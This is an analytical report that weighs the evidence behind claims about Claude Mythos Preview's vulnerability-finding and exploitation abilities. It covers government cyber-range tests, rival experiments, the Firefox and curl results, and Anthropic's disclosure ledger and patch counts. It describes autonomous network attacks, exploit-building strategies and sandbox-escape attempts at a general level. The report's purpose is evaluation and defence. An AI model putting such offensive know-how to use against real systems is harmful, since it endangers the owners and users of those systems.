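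AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

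AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result makes a real difference in capability more likely, since no other model had completed that range.

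The two versions also explain some of the public argument over whether OpenAI had caught up. Epoch AI says that some benchmark comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT‑5.5, while Glasswing members received a considerably stronger one. People who said OpenAI had caught up were often right about the version they were discussing.

These completion rates depend partly on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected the model to do better with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its paper on the ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same gain in earlier models' performance. A well-funded attacker could therefore do better than the published scores.

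AISI's other caveats, however, describe ways the tests were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The ranges had no staff watching for intruders and few of the tools that companies use to detect them, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

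Anthropic's model card describes a very similar result from an unnamed outside tester, in which the model was the first to finish a private corporate range but failed on an industrial one. This may be the same test, so it may not count as a second confirmation.

### Small models and selected code

Many doubts about Mythos trace to one experiment by AISLE, a start-up that sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists Schneier, Marcus and Newport among the commentators who quoted it.

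In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models, many of them open-weight, the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take control of a file server remotely. It was a standard buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a space too small for it. Fort gave each model the one faulty function and explained that its input came from the network. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

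The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because finding it required detecting the faulty comparison of packet numbers. Only one of the eight models identified the whole chain, and another classified the code as robust.

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT‑OSS‑20b still flagged the FreeBSD function as vulnerable after it had been repaired. Fort then tested more of the models on the repaired function, and most of them reported a flaw that was no longer there. The table covers the six models that Fort ran three times on each version of the function.

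| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑OSS‑120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT‑OSS‑20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

Together, the six models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will also flag the real flaws it is shown.

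False alarms are the main reason that recognising a flaw in a selected passage differs from finding it in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model might catch all ten but wrongly flag 5% of the sound functions, a far better rate than most of these models managed on the repaired code. Somebody would then have to check about 500 false alarms along with the ten real flaws. The model would also have to understand how distant parts of the program affect each other, whereas Fort supplied that context and sometimes a hint, such as telling the model to consider what happens when numbers wrap around.

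Fort acknowledged most of this. He described his results as an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in a full search, and said he was not claiming that Mythos lacked capability. He answered the main objection by saying that a good search system narrows down the code before the model analyzes it closely, and that Anthropic's system does this too. If so, the system around the model matters more than the model, and defenders could scan everything with cheap models and filter the results.

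That may turn out to be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. Fort didn't run the small models inside such a system, and the difficulty is largely in the narrowing and filtering that he skipped. He also cites AISLE's record, which includes more than 180 confirmed CVEs. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counted three FreeBSD CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. This is good evidence that a company without Mythos can find serious flaws. It is much weaker evidence about what small models can do, because AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

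AISLE has a commercial reason to reach a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic, because it sells a system that works with any model. It later reused the experiment in a promotional article, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. To its credit, it published its transcripts and its unflattering results on the repaired code.

A second firm, Vidoc, ran a similar test with larger models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT‑5.4 missed it every time. Anyone could buy Opus 4.6 when Anthropic launched Glasswing, so its success is more damaging to the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws. However, Vidoc's testers knew there was a flaw to look for.

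Fort found a clearer gap between Mythos Preview and the small models in building exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw gave the attacker room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them, though several proposed other solutions, which he did not test. ExploitGym required models to produce working attacks, and GLM‑5.1, from a family of open-weight models, succeeded on 4 of the 898 flaws.

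### Firefox and curl

Software maintainers are well placed to judge a model's findings because they know the code and have to deal with false reports. Maintainers at Mozilla and curl reached almost opposite verdicts.

Mozilla, an Anthropic partner, announced in April that it had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150. Readers who looked for 271 CVEs couldn't find them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla groups bugs found internally under shared identifiers. Firefox 150 had three, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 because it includes bugs that Mozilla's staff found by other means.

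Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, even if no one has built a working attack. Mozilla generally gives this rating when a crash shows signs of corrupted memory, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the bug. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

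Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Opus 4.6 had found 22 bugs in Firefox 148, so Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many. This is not a fair comparison of the two models because, between the two efforts, Mozilla built its own system for directing models at particular files, testing suspected bugs and removing duplicates. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla says that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown flaws once it ran inside the new system. Separating the model's effect from the system's would require running both models on the same code with the same budget, and Mozilla hasn't published such a test.

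Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports in full, several months earlier than it normally would, so outsiders can judge the quality of a small sample. The reports include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Mozilla also said that the models repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox using a method that human researchers had used before, and that an earlier change to Firefox's design blocked them each time.

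Stenberg, curl's maintainer, was less impressed. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, signed the contract and waited for weeks, but never received it. Someone else eventually ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent hours on them and accepted only one, which was of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl already documents, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and few of those were mistaken. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had so far been "primarily marketing".

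One in five is a poor rate, but five is a very small sample. Stenberg's team also used a stricter standard than Anthropic's ledger, whose true positive rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a later check of another tool, in which his team confirmed five of 45 reports, or 11%.

Curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos could have found there. This supports Stenberg's view that Mythos was not much better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

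But curl still had many flaws. By late May, a few weeks after the Mythos report, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* announced 22 more, one serious enough that the project moved up its release. Some of these may come from new code, but Mythos probably missed many that were already there when it scanned curl. The scan's cost and length are not public, so it is hard to know whether the model had reached its limit or the person running it had stopped early.

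Neither account gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox and curl contained. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers planted the flaws, so they could count how many each system missed as well as how many it found. The competitors did not score their own results, and the organisers published the costs. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived for decades, but a test like this would answer most of the questions that the Firefox and curl accounts leave open. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

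### Which of the claims hold

The evidence supports the first claim, that Mythos Preview is very capable. AISI, which had no product to promote, found that the model could do things no earlier model had done. The academic benchmarks and the flaws that Mozilla fixed also support the claim. The sceptical accounts are compatible with it, since Fort says outright that the model is capable and Stenberg says that all modern models are good at finding flaws. The same tests show that GPT‑5.5 is very capable too. None of them included Microsoft's MDASH or the restricted security models that Google offers its partners, so they provide no evidence about those systems.

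The second claim, that the model was far ahead of its rivals, is only partly true. It was clearly ahead at exploiting flaws, but not for long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a similar model, and questioned that estimate just four weeks after the launch. Epoch AI combined the benchmark scores and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13 months) and GPT‑5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5 months). Both models succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest single tasks, so those results no longer show which model is better.

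The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than other models at finding flaws is weak. The Vidoc test, curl's experience and Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 all suggest that models already on sale could find many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could still save maintainers a lot of time. But a security team without access to Mythos could have started searching its code with another model on the day Glasswing launched, and Mozilla advises other projects to do so.

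Open-weight models were further behind. AISI found that GLM‑5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on a set of narrow security tasks, and that DeepSeek's V4‑Pro matched one released five months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these gaps can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT‑5.5, which had moved ahead unusually fast.

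The third claim, that the danger was imminent, is the least tested. The strongest results come from networks that nobody was defending, a JavaScript engine without its sandbox, and programs with their usual protections switched off. Both the ExploitGym results and Mozilla's account show that models did worse when defences were in place. This doesn't establish that the danger was small, because AISI had not tested the model against a defended network.

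The danger also depends on the target. AISI's range is a lot like the network of a small company with old software, reused passwords and nobody checking the alerts, and very little like that of a large bank with staff watching around the clock. For the small company, the test results are worrying as they stand.

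## Counting findings, reports and patches

Anthropic was publishing large totals before Glasswing existed, starting in February 2026, when it credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 flaws. The Hacker News (2026) called all of them high-severity, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher had validated each one. Anthropic named three of the affected projects: Ghostscript (which handles PDF files), OpenSC (smart cards) and CGIF (which writes GIF images).

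Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, looked for those three two weeks later. He found a fix in each project's public code, so the maintainers evidently thought the flaws were worth fixing. But none seemed to have a CVE, and only CGIF had included its fix in a release that users could install. He wondered whether all the others lacked CVEs too. At that point an outsider could check well under 1% of the claim. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, repeated the total in March. They also reported 22 Firefox flaws with Mozilla's own severity ratings, a much smaller claim that was far easier to check.

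In April the claim grew to "thousands". About a week after the Glasswing launch, VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Thirty-five were for flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, mostly for flaws in Firefox. The only one VulnCheck could tie directly to Glasswing was CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD file-server flaw that Fort showed to small models.

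A search like this misses flaws that are still private, flaws whose maintainers never asked for a CVE, and records that credit the finder in some other way. VulnCheck also wrongly described the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws as still awaiting patches, although Anthropic had said that maintainers had fixed all three. Still, one attributable CVE was very little compared with thousands of claimed flaws.

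On 22 May Anthropic launched a public dashboard that included the disclosure ledger. The next day Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the opening figures to a public mailing list: Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. He pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means "reported to the maintainer" but is easy to misread as "published".

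Anthropic then did not update the ledger for about three months. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found in June that the ledger still marked only 27 flaws as fixed, omitted the FreeBSD flaw, and had ten entries that Anthropic had not revealed by the 90-day deadline. Anthropic updated it in bulk in late August, and again on 2 October and 2 November. The November version includes the FreeBSD flaw.

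### From candidates to patches

Anthropic passes some of Claude's candidate findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. It sends others to maintainers without outside review. The table compares the first dashboard with the one for 2 November. The May counts for outside review come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the other counts come from Anthropic.

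| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports it sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
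| Patches as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The complaint by Schneier that maintainers had patched almost nothing was fair on either ratio in May, but the two ratios answer different questions.

Dividing patches by reports gives the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers have fixed so far. This is the better guide to whether the reports are useful, though it lags because maintainers need time to act on recent reports. Dividing patches by candidates gives the share of all candidates that have been patched. This gives some idea of how far Anthropic is from finishing, but is a poor measure of the quality of the work. The candidates include thousands of unchecked guesses, and their number grows whenever Anthropic runs the model on more code, so Anthropic could have raised this ratio by searching less.

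In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason had weakened by 2 November, when the 1,596 reports from before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, the patch rate would be only 39%, or somewhat higher after removing duplicates.

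Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that 530 of its reports concerned high- or critical-severity flaws and that maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches among the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. Anthropic said serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws maintainers have already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases.

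Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the November reports (3,225 of 5,087) without outside review. At launch, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before Anthropic sent it, and promised to announce any relaxation of that rule in advance. Six weeks later, Anthropic had already sent 1,129 unvetted reports. In its May update, it explained that it did this when maintainers asked, which is a good reason, but it didn't mention having given notice. Its November explanation was looser. It wrote that it reports some flaws directly and that this "also happens" when maintainers request it, which implies that it sent some direct reports without a request. It warns that the direct reports may contain false positives, and it doesn't say how many of the 629 patches came from them.

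Between the two dashboards, Anthropic added about 15,000 candidates and about 3,500 reports, so its backlog of unreported candidates rose from about 21,400 to 32,900. Garrity had calculated in June that clearing the backlog at the pace then would take roughly 2.4 years. Many candidates would fail a check, so the more worrying backlog is the flaws that the firms have confirmed but Anthropic has not reported. By subtraction, that number rose from about 1,260 in May to about 4,150 in November. Some are duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

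The table's two columns are not perfectly comparable. Three of Anthropic's totals, including reports sent, fell between 2 October and 2 November because the company had found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates in the November ledger. If all of them had stayed in the total, the patch rate would have been about 9% instead of 12.4%. Removing duplicates therefore probably explains part of the improvement since May, but not all of it.

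The label "Glasswing" is also imprecise. The dashboard covers flaws that any Claude model has found since November 2025, so it may well include some of February's 500, and it doesn't separate Mythos Preview's findings from those of earlier models. More importantly, it records Anthropic's own search of open-source code, which the company could have run without giving any outside defender access to the model.

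### Projecting from a sample

At launch, Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws, though people had checked relatively few. To support this, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. They said that if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

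The main weakness of the 198-bug sample is that Anthropic did not choose it at random. By its own description, it sent the highest-severity bugs to the reviewers. The 89% agreement rate therefore shows how well Claude rated the findings it considered most serious, and gives much less information about the others. Critics emphasized the sample's size, but a random sample of 198 would put the true rate of agreement between about 85% and 93%, which is precise enough.

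The May projection was more careful. It went as follows:

1. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical.
2. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202.
3. They found that 1,587 were real (90.6%), and that 1,094 were both real and serious (62.4%).
4. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202, which gives about 3,870, and announced that it was on track for "nearly 3,900" serious flaws.

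Only the 1,094 had been checked. The other 2,780 or so came from assuming that the 4,450 unchecked candidates would turn out as well as the checked ones. If the checked candidates were selected at random, chance error would put the total between roughly 3,700 and 4,000. If Anthropic instead reviewed its most convincing candidates first, the total could be far lower. It would be about 2,870 if only 40% of the unchecked candidates were real and serious, and about 1,980 if only 20% were.

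There is some reason to expect the reviewed candidates to differ from the rest. Echo, a software supply-chain company quoted by Help Net Security, thought they were unlikely to be a random sample. Carlini and colleagues explained that an automatic tool can detect errors in how a program uses memory, so reports of these errors are almost always real. There is no such test for mistakes in a program's logic. If reviewers received the memory errors first, the early results would overstate how many of the remaining candidates are real.

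However, the confirmation rate rose as the firms reviewed more candidates. They confirmed 90.8% of those they had reviewed by May and 95.7% of the 4,476 they reviewed after that. If Anthropic had used up its best candidates first, the rate should have fallen. This isn't decisive, because Anthropic kept adding new candidates, some from newer models, and could keep choosing the best from a larger pool.

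The projection could also be too low. It assumes that none of the 16,817 candidates Mythos rated medium or low was serious, but reviewers sometimes raise a rating. Duplicates could make the projection too high, and Anthropic has found many among its reports. The 1,094 figure is best treated as the result and 3,900 as a guess. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would have made the projection much more reliable.

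### What the fingerprints prove

Each fingerprint in the ledger goes through four steps.

1. Anthropic writes up the finding as a text file. The file gives the project, the flaw's location, a description, instructions for reproducing it, and the severity ratings from Claude and the reviewing firm, if one has looked at it. The fields follow a fixed order with no stray spaces, so the same content always makes the same file.
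2. A standard public function called SHA-3-512 converts the file into a string of 128 characters, the hash. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string.
3. Anthropic publishes the hash and keeps the file private.
4. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function on it and see whether the hash matches.

Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash, so a match proves that Anthropic had written the details by the time it published the hash. It could not, for example, read a maintainer's security notice in September and pretend to have described that flaw in May. It also could not quietly lower Claude's severity rating after a maintainer disagreed, because the original rating is in the file.

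A match doesn't prove that the details are true, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that the files behind their own launch-day hashes "could be empty". The severity rating in the file is only what Claude or the firm believed at the time. A match also doesn't prove that the flaw was new, since the hash would still match if another researcher had found it first or if the writer had copied it from a public bug tracker. Outsiders can judge accuracy, severity and novelty only after Anthropic reveals the file, and mostly from how the maintainer responds.

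Two details of the ledger weaken it a little. First, Anthropic takes the "date committed" for each entry from its own records, and says this can be earlier than the date on which it computed or listed the hash. The proof therefore starts on the day outsiders could first see the hash, which for entries added in the August bulk update was in August. Second, Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't hide how many findings it has abandoned, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date and can't learn what went wrong.

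### VulnCheck's audits

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 2,736 entries in the ledger after the August update. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not fixed, and 191 as not yet reported. It had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. But it claimed 421 patches on the dashboard, more than twice the 202 marked as fixed in the ledger.

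Anthropic's disclosure policy may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes the full technical details, so that users have time to update. The ledger probably still lists a flaw as reported and unfixed if a maintainer has patched it but Anthropic has not yet revealed it.

That explanation should no longer have applied by November. Anthropic had counted the 421 patches by early September, so the 45-day wait for those ended by late October. Yet on 2 November its ledger listed only 217 entries as fixed, 15 more than in September, while its dashboard total had risen by 208 to 629. The normal wait cannot explain most of that gap. Anthropic's policy allows longer delays for widely used software, so it may have relied on that, or it may be slow to reveal entries. The ledger lists a fix for only about a third of the patches Anthropic claims.

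The count of 217 fixes is a poor measure of the program's total effect, although people have used it as one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported Garrity's November audit as finding that Glasswing had led to only 217 fixes. That number leaves out the patches that Anthropic counts but hasn't revealed, as well as the fixes partners made in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 bugs in one version of Firefox.

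Garrity noticed in September that withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered the fixed ones, and cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. This part of the audit is less convincing. Anthropic uses "withdrawn" for findings it has retracted, findings that repeat a known issue, and entries it replaced because an edit to the text changed the hash. A duplicate is a flaw that Claude found twice, and it may be real. The true positive rate counts duplicates, so a ledger full of them is compatible with a high rate. However, outsiders can't tell how many of the 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn by November were mistakes, so they have to take this explanation on trust as well.

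He had a stronger case with 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If Anthropic marked all 18 as fixed, they make up about one in eleven of the fixed entries, and its reports can't have caused those repairs. Anthropic says its dashboard counts only patches made after its report, which should exclude these 18. But even a patch made after a report may not have resulted from it, because the maintainer may have heard about the flaw from someone else. In June Garrity mentioned an OpenSSL flaw for which AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps will probably become more common the longer Anthropic holds confirmed flaws without reporting them.

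The number of public identifiers isn't a reliable count of flaws or patches. In September Garrity found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 on the separate list of CVEs, and a similar mismatch for GitHub advisories. By November the dashboard total was 733 identifiers, more than the number of patches. One reason is that a single flaw can have several identifiers, as with a FreeBSD flaw in the November list that has two CVEs. A project can also issue an identifier before it has a fix.

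VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when free public data look unreliable, and the September audit ends by inviting readers to try its data. But anyone can download the ledger that the counts come from, and Garrity credits it as a meaningful first step by Anthropic. The commercial interest is more likely to affect how he presents the numbers than the numbers themselves. In November, for example, he compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which are the smallest available count of fixes and the largest available count of findings.

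### How serious the flaws were

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He didn't give the number of entries. Help Net Security described a smaller comparison with a similar result. Of 27 flaws with CVEs, Mythos rated eight as critical, but outside scoring confirmed only one of those ratings. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's was higher in 13 of those.

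Two examples suggest why. In Temporal Server, which manages long-running computing tasks, Mythos found a flaw that let an attacker interfere with other users' tasks, and rated it critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password or key. In the storage system MinIO, Mythos also rated a flaw critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. That attack required the system's most powerful credential and only let the attacker read data. In both cases the model apparently analyzed the code correctly but didn't account for how people would run the software.

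Anthropic's own comparison looks much better. In its November dashboard, which covers 1,868 findings, Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms agreed exactly on 88.0%. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms put 1,373 of them (96%) in one of those two categories. The equivalent figure in May was 62.4%.

Much of the difference probably comes from which findings Anthropic included, though Claude may also have become better at rating flaws. The May figure covers every serious-rated candidate that reviewers had checked, including the false ones. The November table covers only findings in the ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to the serious ones. A flaw that a firm dismissed or downgraded is less likely to reach the ledger. Even among these selected findings, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's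 302 critical ratings.

Anthropic explains the gap by saying that maintainers apply project-specific rules, which Claude doesn't have when it assesses a flaw. This is fair, and a maintainer may also have some incentive to play down a flaw in their own software. But Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. By that standard, only about half of the flaws in Garrity's comparison were serious.

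He also objected that Anthropic publishes a one-word rating without the reasoning. Security teams normally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which builds a score out of ten from the answers to separate questions, such as whether the attacker needs a password and whether they can change data or only read it. With those answers, a reader could see where Claude and a maintainer disagreed. Without them, readers can roughly correct any total of flaws that Claude rated serious by cutting it by between a third and a half. The outside firms' verdicts in May imply a cut of 38%, and the maintainers' ratings imply about 44%.

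### The partners' ten thousand and the promised report

The largest number in the May update has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic wrote that more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws had been found in a month of using Mythos Preview. At the top of the post it credited the total to "we and our approximately 50 partners", but further down it credited the partners alone. If the first version is right and the total includes Anthropic's own 6,202 candidates, the partners found closer to 4,000. The second version is more likely, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also credits the partners alone, but Anthropic should have been clearer about who found the flaws, because the total was its main result.

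These findings matter more than Anthropic's own for judging the program, because they show what defenders did with their early access. There is no public ledger for them. Anthropic did not say who rated their severity, how many had been confirmed by a person, how many were duplicates or how many the partners had fixed. It gave a breakdown only for Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Adding the 180 that Mozilla rated as high severity gives 580, or about 6% of the total. If the other partners relied on Claude's severity ratings, their totals would need to be cut by the same third to a half.

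Partners have understandable reasons for keeping quiet, since many of the flaws are in private code and a list would help attackers. The original arrangement also included confidentiality clauses. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic said partners had asked for those protections, and that it had since adapted them to let partners share findings publicly. Since then, partners could apparently have published how many flaws they had confirmed and repaired.

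Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It found that notable organisations published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Mythos contributing to the increase, but the same organisations could also use other companies' models, and one CVE can cover many bugs, as Mozilla's do. The increase makes a large total from the partners more believable but does not confirm the figure of 10,000.

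Anthropic had promised more than this in its launch announcement, which said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and, as far as it could disclose them, the vulnerabilities fixed. The deadline was 6 July, and VulnCheck expected a full public account around then. The May update, published on day 45, met the deadline and contained lessons and counts. There is no obvious sign of a separate report in July. Anthropic added a note to the announcement on 6 October, but only about the new access tiers. At the start of December, Anthropic's program page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, still listed only the launch announcement. That is weak evidence that there was no July report, because companies often neglect such pages.

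If the May update was the promised report, Anthropic kept the promise for open-source software by giving the number of patches and starting to list the flaws they fixed. For the partners' own software, it gave a few examples, such as Firefox, but no total for what the partners had fixed.

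## Whether the fixes made anyone safer

By November maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, but that number doesn't measure how much safer users became. A fix protects people only if an attacker would have used the flaw, nobody else would have fixed it as soon, and users install the patch. Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that researchers find.

### A simple calculation

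The benefit of a program is roughly:

Benefit = N × p × s × H − A − M

- N is the number of flaws fixed.
- p is the chance that attackers would have used a flaw before somebody else fixed it.
- s is the share of users who install the fix in time.
- H is the harm an attack would have done if nobody had installed the fix.
- A is the harm done by attackers who learn about flaws by studying the published patches.
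- M is the cost of maintainers' time, including time spent on reports that turn out to be wrong.

The table applies this to two imaginary programs. Every number in it is invented.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of attack before another fix | 0.2% | 3% |
| Share of users who install | 30% | 80% |
| Harm per attack | $2 million | $5 million |
| Harm avoided | $1.2 million | $12 million |
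| Harm from studied patches | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Maintainers' time | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Net benefit | $0.1 million | $10.4 million |

Program 1 fixes a thousand flaws in obscure libraries, two of which would have led to attacks. Program 2 fixes a hundred flaws in software that faces the internet, three of which would have led to attacks. Program 2 is worth about a hundred times as much, mainly because its users install the fixes and its maintainers waste less time. If only 40% of its users installed the fixes, the harm avoided would fall by $6 million, as much as if the program had found only half the flaws.

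The formula is crude because it multiplies averages. For example, it will overstate the benefit if attackers prefer software that people rarely update. A careful estimate would calculate the benefit for each flaw separately and add up the results.

The value of p is particularly hard to guess. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He told contributors that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else probably had too. A program may therefore add little, since another defender would soon have reported the flaw. But attackers can use the same tools, so an attack may also have been likely. Which effect is larger depends on whether a defender or an attacker would have found the flaw next.

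### What attackers have used

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) has the best public data on attacks. Garrity combined his own record of Anthropic's discoveries with a Berkeley list of flaws found with AI, for a total of 1,061 CVEs. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with his rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the same half-year. He concluded that flaws found with AI were no more likely to attract attackers than others.

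The two rates aren't quite comparable. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that newly turned up in attacks, including flaws published years ago, divided by the number of CVEs published in the half-year. The 1.3% covers only attacks on the AI-found flaws. A closer comparison would use the roughly 200 new CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs implied by Garrity's figures. That rate is too low because it leaves out slower attacks, but attackers may have used AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new ones. With only 14 cases, the difference could also be chance, and the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

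For Glasswing, Garrity matched 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's ledger and found that attackers had exploited one of them. An exploitation rate of 1.3% would give one or two, so this is no evidence that these flaws were more or less dangerous than usual.

A low exploitation rate doesn't show whether these programs made anyone safer. The flaws may have mattered so little that attackers would have ignored them anyway, or maintainers may have fixed dangerous flaws in time. Critics who cite the low rate as proof of hype are assuming the first explanation, and a developer who cited it as proof of success would be assuming the second. The rate measures attacks that happened despite a fix, but the benefit depends on how many would have happened without one.

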